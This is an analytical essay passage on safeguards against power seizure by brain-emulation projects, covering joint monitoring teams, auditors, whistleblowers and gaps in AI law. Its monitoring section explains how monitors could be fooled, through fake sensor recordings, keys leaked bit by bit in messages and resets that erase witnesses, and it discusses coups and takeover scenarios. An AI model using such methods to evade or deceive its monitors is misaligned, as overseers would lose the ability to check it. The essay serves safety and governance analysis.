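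A project might start with emulations of several people without anyone planning it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that emulation may be safer if projects scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the beginning. They call this a weaker prediction that depends on the scenario. The larger number would probably come from many stored scans becoming usable at once. But the people scanned couldn't check each other's power if one administrator decided which scans to run.

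Equal groups might not stay equal for long. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records one reason from Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A human billionaire who leads badly gets little from extra money, because organisations are hard to manage. An emulation can spend money directly on more copies with the same goal, so a thousand times the resources might bring a thousand times the capacity. If two groups begin with ten copies each, and one doubles every eight months while the other doubles every twelve, they will have 80 and 40 copies after two years. Eckersley feared that the type that copied itself most could end up owning everything, even without violence. Starting with several groups would therefore require fixed shares of computing power as well as a common starting date,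 and someone to enforce them.

He also worried that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other might attack first. Choosing subjects for their opposing loyalties would increase that fear. If both groups run at five times human speed, they experience a one-week crisis as five weeks, while the humans who might mediate have only one week to think. Starting with copies of several people makes it less likely that one person takes over, but more likely that the groups fight. Which risk is greater depends largely on whether each group can see what the others are doing.

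### Joint monitoring teams

Shulman suggested a way for rival groups to watch each other. He imagined two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person. They want a treaty against dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors roam freely, because inspectors would learn secrets useful in a war.

His solution is a joint team with at least one copy from each group. The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read, which is supposed to stop the host from tampering with it. All members see the same camera and sensor feeds, and they observe and test the people and emulations covered by the treaty. Each member can raise an alarm independently, so only one needs to be honest. The team sends short, public messages to prevent hidden codes. It regularly returns to its saved state and forgets what it saw, which protects the host's secrets.

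The same arrangement could work inside a project. Human supervisors would struggle to follow a copied engineer running at five times human speed, but emulated monitors running as fast as the engineer could keep up. A company that refused to admit inspectors for fear of losing trade secrets might accept emulated inspectors that kept no memories past the end of the day. Monitoring would use a lot of hardware. If each team of three monitors watched four copies, a project with 20 working copies would need 15 monitors, which would cost about $600,000 an hour on the earlier estimates.

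The most serious weakness is that the monitors run on computers someone else controls. They learn about the world only through data, so an administrator could deceive them with a recording of normal activity, whereas a human inspector can search the site in person and open unmarked doors. Publishing the program's code lets everyone check its design, but not whether the host is running that program or an altered version. Each group would therefore need its own trusted people in the machine room, and the scheme would again depend partly on humans.

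Monitors who remember only one day may also miss an insider who moves one chip's worth of computing each day, since one day's amount may be too small to alarm them. They could leave notes for the next team, but the notes could also leak the secrets that forgetting was meant to protect. Keeping messages short doesn't entirely prevent this, because a cryptographic key is often 256 bits long and could be sent in 256 yes-or-no messages. If the messages were public, someone might notice a pattern, unless the sender had disguised it as routine reports.

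Adding more teams would also improve safety less than it seems to, because a plotter who won over one monitor could probably win over its copies in every team. False alarms are another problem, because a single group can raise one alone. If each of three groups independently has a one in ten chance of being untrustworthy, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one is. A dishonest group could use false alarms to halt its rivals' work or demand a larger share of the machines.

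The scheme also can't start until emulations of several people exist. If one person's emulation works a year before the next, its copies can't be teamed with anyone else's during the year when that person has the greatest advantage, so humans would have to monitor them. If the teams eventually worked on a large scale, Shulman expected that they could hold together a single world authority, which might uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

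### Whether to publish the methods

Publishing the project's scanning methods and software would reduce its lead, because other groups could follow quickly. Outside programmers could also look for hidden features that favoured one person's copies. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that openness makes emulation safer only if people can secure the computers that run it. They think openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

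Computer security matters because every copy of an emulation needs computing power to run. If owners can keep control of their processors, a copy group has to buy or rent every machine it uses, so its size is limited by its budget and by other people's willingness to deal with it. If processors are easy to steal, a group skilled at hacking can multiply without paying, and use the extra copies to break into more computers. Publishing the emulation software would then let many more people start doing this. Eckersley and Sandberg expect theft on this scale to upset the balance of power between states. They see some reason to think computers can be made secure, and tentatively favour open research.

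That conclusion needs some changes for insiders. Even an open project would want to keep its brain files private, since anyone who downloaded one could run and mistreat the person in it. A few people would therefore still control the project's files and machines, and they could start unapproved copies. Openness would let others respond sooner, but it would not help much if scanning was the slow step, because rivals with the software would still need years to image a brain.

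Better security against outsiders does little to stop an insider, who already has access. Poor security also lets in rivals who could steal the first file and end the insider's monopoly. But an insider who can seize machines elsewhere no longer needs managers to approve the computing. The case for openness is therefore stronger while each emulation needs too many chips to steal unnoticed, and people would need to reconsider it as that number fell.

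If strong AI arrives before brain emulation, it will also help determine whether computers can be secure. Forethought wants people to use AI's skill at finding weaknesses to protect essential systems before that skill becomes widely available. An emulation project would take a larger risk if it published its software before that work was done.

Carboncopies is much less worried about violence from emulations. It expects early work to be open source, and thinks a truly evil person would "light up like a beacon" by using extraordinary amounts of power and buying suspicious amounts of hardware. It makes an exception for someone inside one of the few very large data centres, which it says are under constant watch. That exception covers an insider at an emulation project, which has already bought the chips and accounted for its power use. The people watching the data centre may also work for the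 insider.

There is also a case for limiting the technology to a few owners. Operators who alter emulations to make them more productive may gradually change what the emulations value, and preventing this would require everyone able to make such alterations to agree to stop in time. One regulated owner could manage that more easily than thousands of separate users. This is a good argument for concentrating ownership to prevent accidents, but such a monopoly would also help insiders seize power.

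A middle course is to share the methods with several parties but not with everyone. Forethought recommends this for dangerous AI capabilities, because a coup is more likely when only one group has access, while open access helps terrorists and hostile states. An emulation project could give its full software and designs to an outside auditor, a legislature's technical staff and an allied government. Each could then check the project's claims and build its own version if the project turned dangerous, though building one would take time.

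### Outside auditors

Forethought wants AI companies to tell outsiders what their systems can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. If publishing everything would be unsafe, companies should still share the information with many of their employees, government officials, legislators from all the main parties and expert bodies. Independent auditors would need enough access to check that the information was true and that the company had good reasons for anything it withheld. Legislators could then act on a report without having to understand the technology themselves.

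For emulation, the auditors would have to see the project's files, its register, its computing accounts and how it chose its subjects. They should also be able to interview any copy in private, on machines the project's managers can't observe. Since a copied insider's disloyalty leaves no traces in the file, a copy's answers may be among the best evidence.

Yearly visits by outside auditors would be far too rare. A copy running at five times human speed would live through five years between visits, and a plot could begin and finish in that time. The auditors would have to work inside the project all year round. Working alongside the staff every day, they may come to share the staff's outlook, and rotating them would help prevent this. A resident auditor with access to brain files could also steal one, so it would help to let auditors inspect files only in the company of project staff.

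The project should not be able to dismiss its auditors or choose their replacements. Forethought prefers independent auditors because they have fewer conflicts of interest. As a fallback, it suggests giving internal teams full access and outsiders less, but this would be weak against a chief executive, who controls the internal team. An executive might also deny auditors access altogether, so somebody needs the power to stop the work if that happens. Computing suppliers might have that power over a project that rented its chips, and they could write audit rights into the lease. This check would not apply to a project that owned its chips or to a government.

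A single national project would be especially hard to audit, because outsiders might not understand its methods. Forethought would prefer that governments not merge AI projects unless they must to reduce some other risk. If governments do merge them, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the result, and limits on what any one official can decide alone. These proposals suit emulation well, because courts and opposition legislators do not answer to the officials who could overrule everyone inside the project. But courts and legislators can judge only what they are shown, and the executive usually decides what is secret.

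### Whistleblowers

Forethought treats whistleblowing as a failsafe for when these arrangements don't bring out important information. It recommends secure channels for reports and protection against retaliation. Whistleblowing is a weaker safeguard when fewer people could report. If each of 100 employees who knew about a plot had an independent 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. If copies replaced all but ten of them, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. To preserve this safeguard, a project should keep a fair number of people close to the work even after copies could do it more cheaply.

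State control of the project could weaken whistleblowing as a safeguard just when officials became the main danger. According to Open Philanthropy, Eckersley said in 2015 that the United States did not protect whistleblowers well, especially those with security clearances, and that it aggressively pursued employees and journalists who exposed classified material that arguably involved wrongdoing. Even if that has changed since, an engineer at a classified project could commit a serious crime just by telling a reporter, a risk that an engineer at a private company would not face. Engineers at a classified project would need a lawful way to reach someone with a clearance who did not work for the executive, such as a judge or a member of an opposition party.

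Copies could be whistleblowers too. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup, and an honest person's copy might do so without any training. It would need a channel that its operators could not cut. It might also run out of time, since an insider who reset the copies every night would delete any copy that had noticed something, and its replacement would not remember it. The project could have an outside body store the final state of every deleted copy for a few years, so that investigators could restart a copy and ask what it had seen. But the store would soon hold thousands of people, and anyone who stole it could run them all.

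A copy would also have trouble knowing whom to believe. If it expected forged offers of pardon, it would reasonably ignore a real one. Before the scan, the subject and an outside auditor could agree on a secret phrase to prove a message was genuine. But an operator who saw the auditor use the phrase could reset the copy and repeat it to the copy, which would then believe the operator. Using a different phrase for each message wouldn't help, because the reset copy wouldn't remember which ones the auditor had already used. The auditor would have to speak to copies on separate machines, so this safeguard also depends on the auditors' access.

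### Whether existing rules would apply

Forethought wants governments to use laws, regulation and the terms of their AI purchases to require safeguards against coups. Rules written for AI might not cover emulations, depending on their definitions. A law about models trained on large collections of data might not apply, because an emulation's knowledge comes from the life of the person scanned. Engineers would fit the model to recordings of the brain, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as training.

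A threshold for computing power would raise a similar difficulty. A law might cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The detailed model that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so one emulation running at human speed would pass that total after 83 days. But the law might not count those operations, because the emulation would be using them to think rather than to train. A law based on what a system can do, whatever its origin, would be more likely to cover an emulation. Whistleblower protection that covered only employees might also exclude a copy who reported a plot.

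Medical ethics comes closer. Feygin and colleagues argue that scanning would fall under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, including research on identifiable human material and data, and that work on the finished emulation arguably could too. An ethics board following the declaration would ask whether the engineer being scanned understood the risks and had agreed freely. Because the principles exist to protect volunteers from researchers, the board would have no particular reason to ask what the engineer might do with twenty copies.

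A legislature that wanted someone to ask that question would probably have to mention emulation by name. Forethought argues that even powerful people have an interest in safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. Once an emulation project had chosen its first subject, there would be much less uncertainty about this, and the subject's allies would have something to lose from stricter rules.
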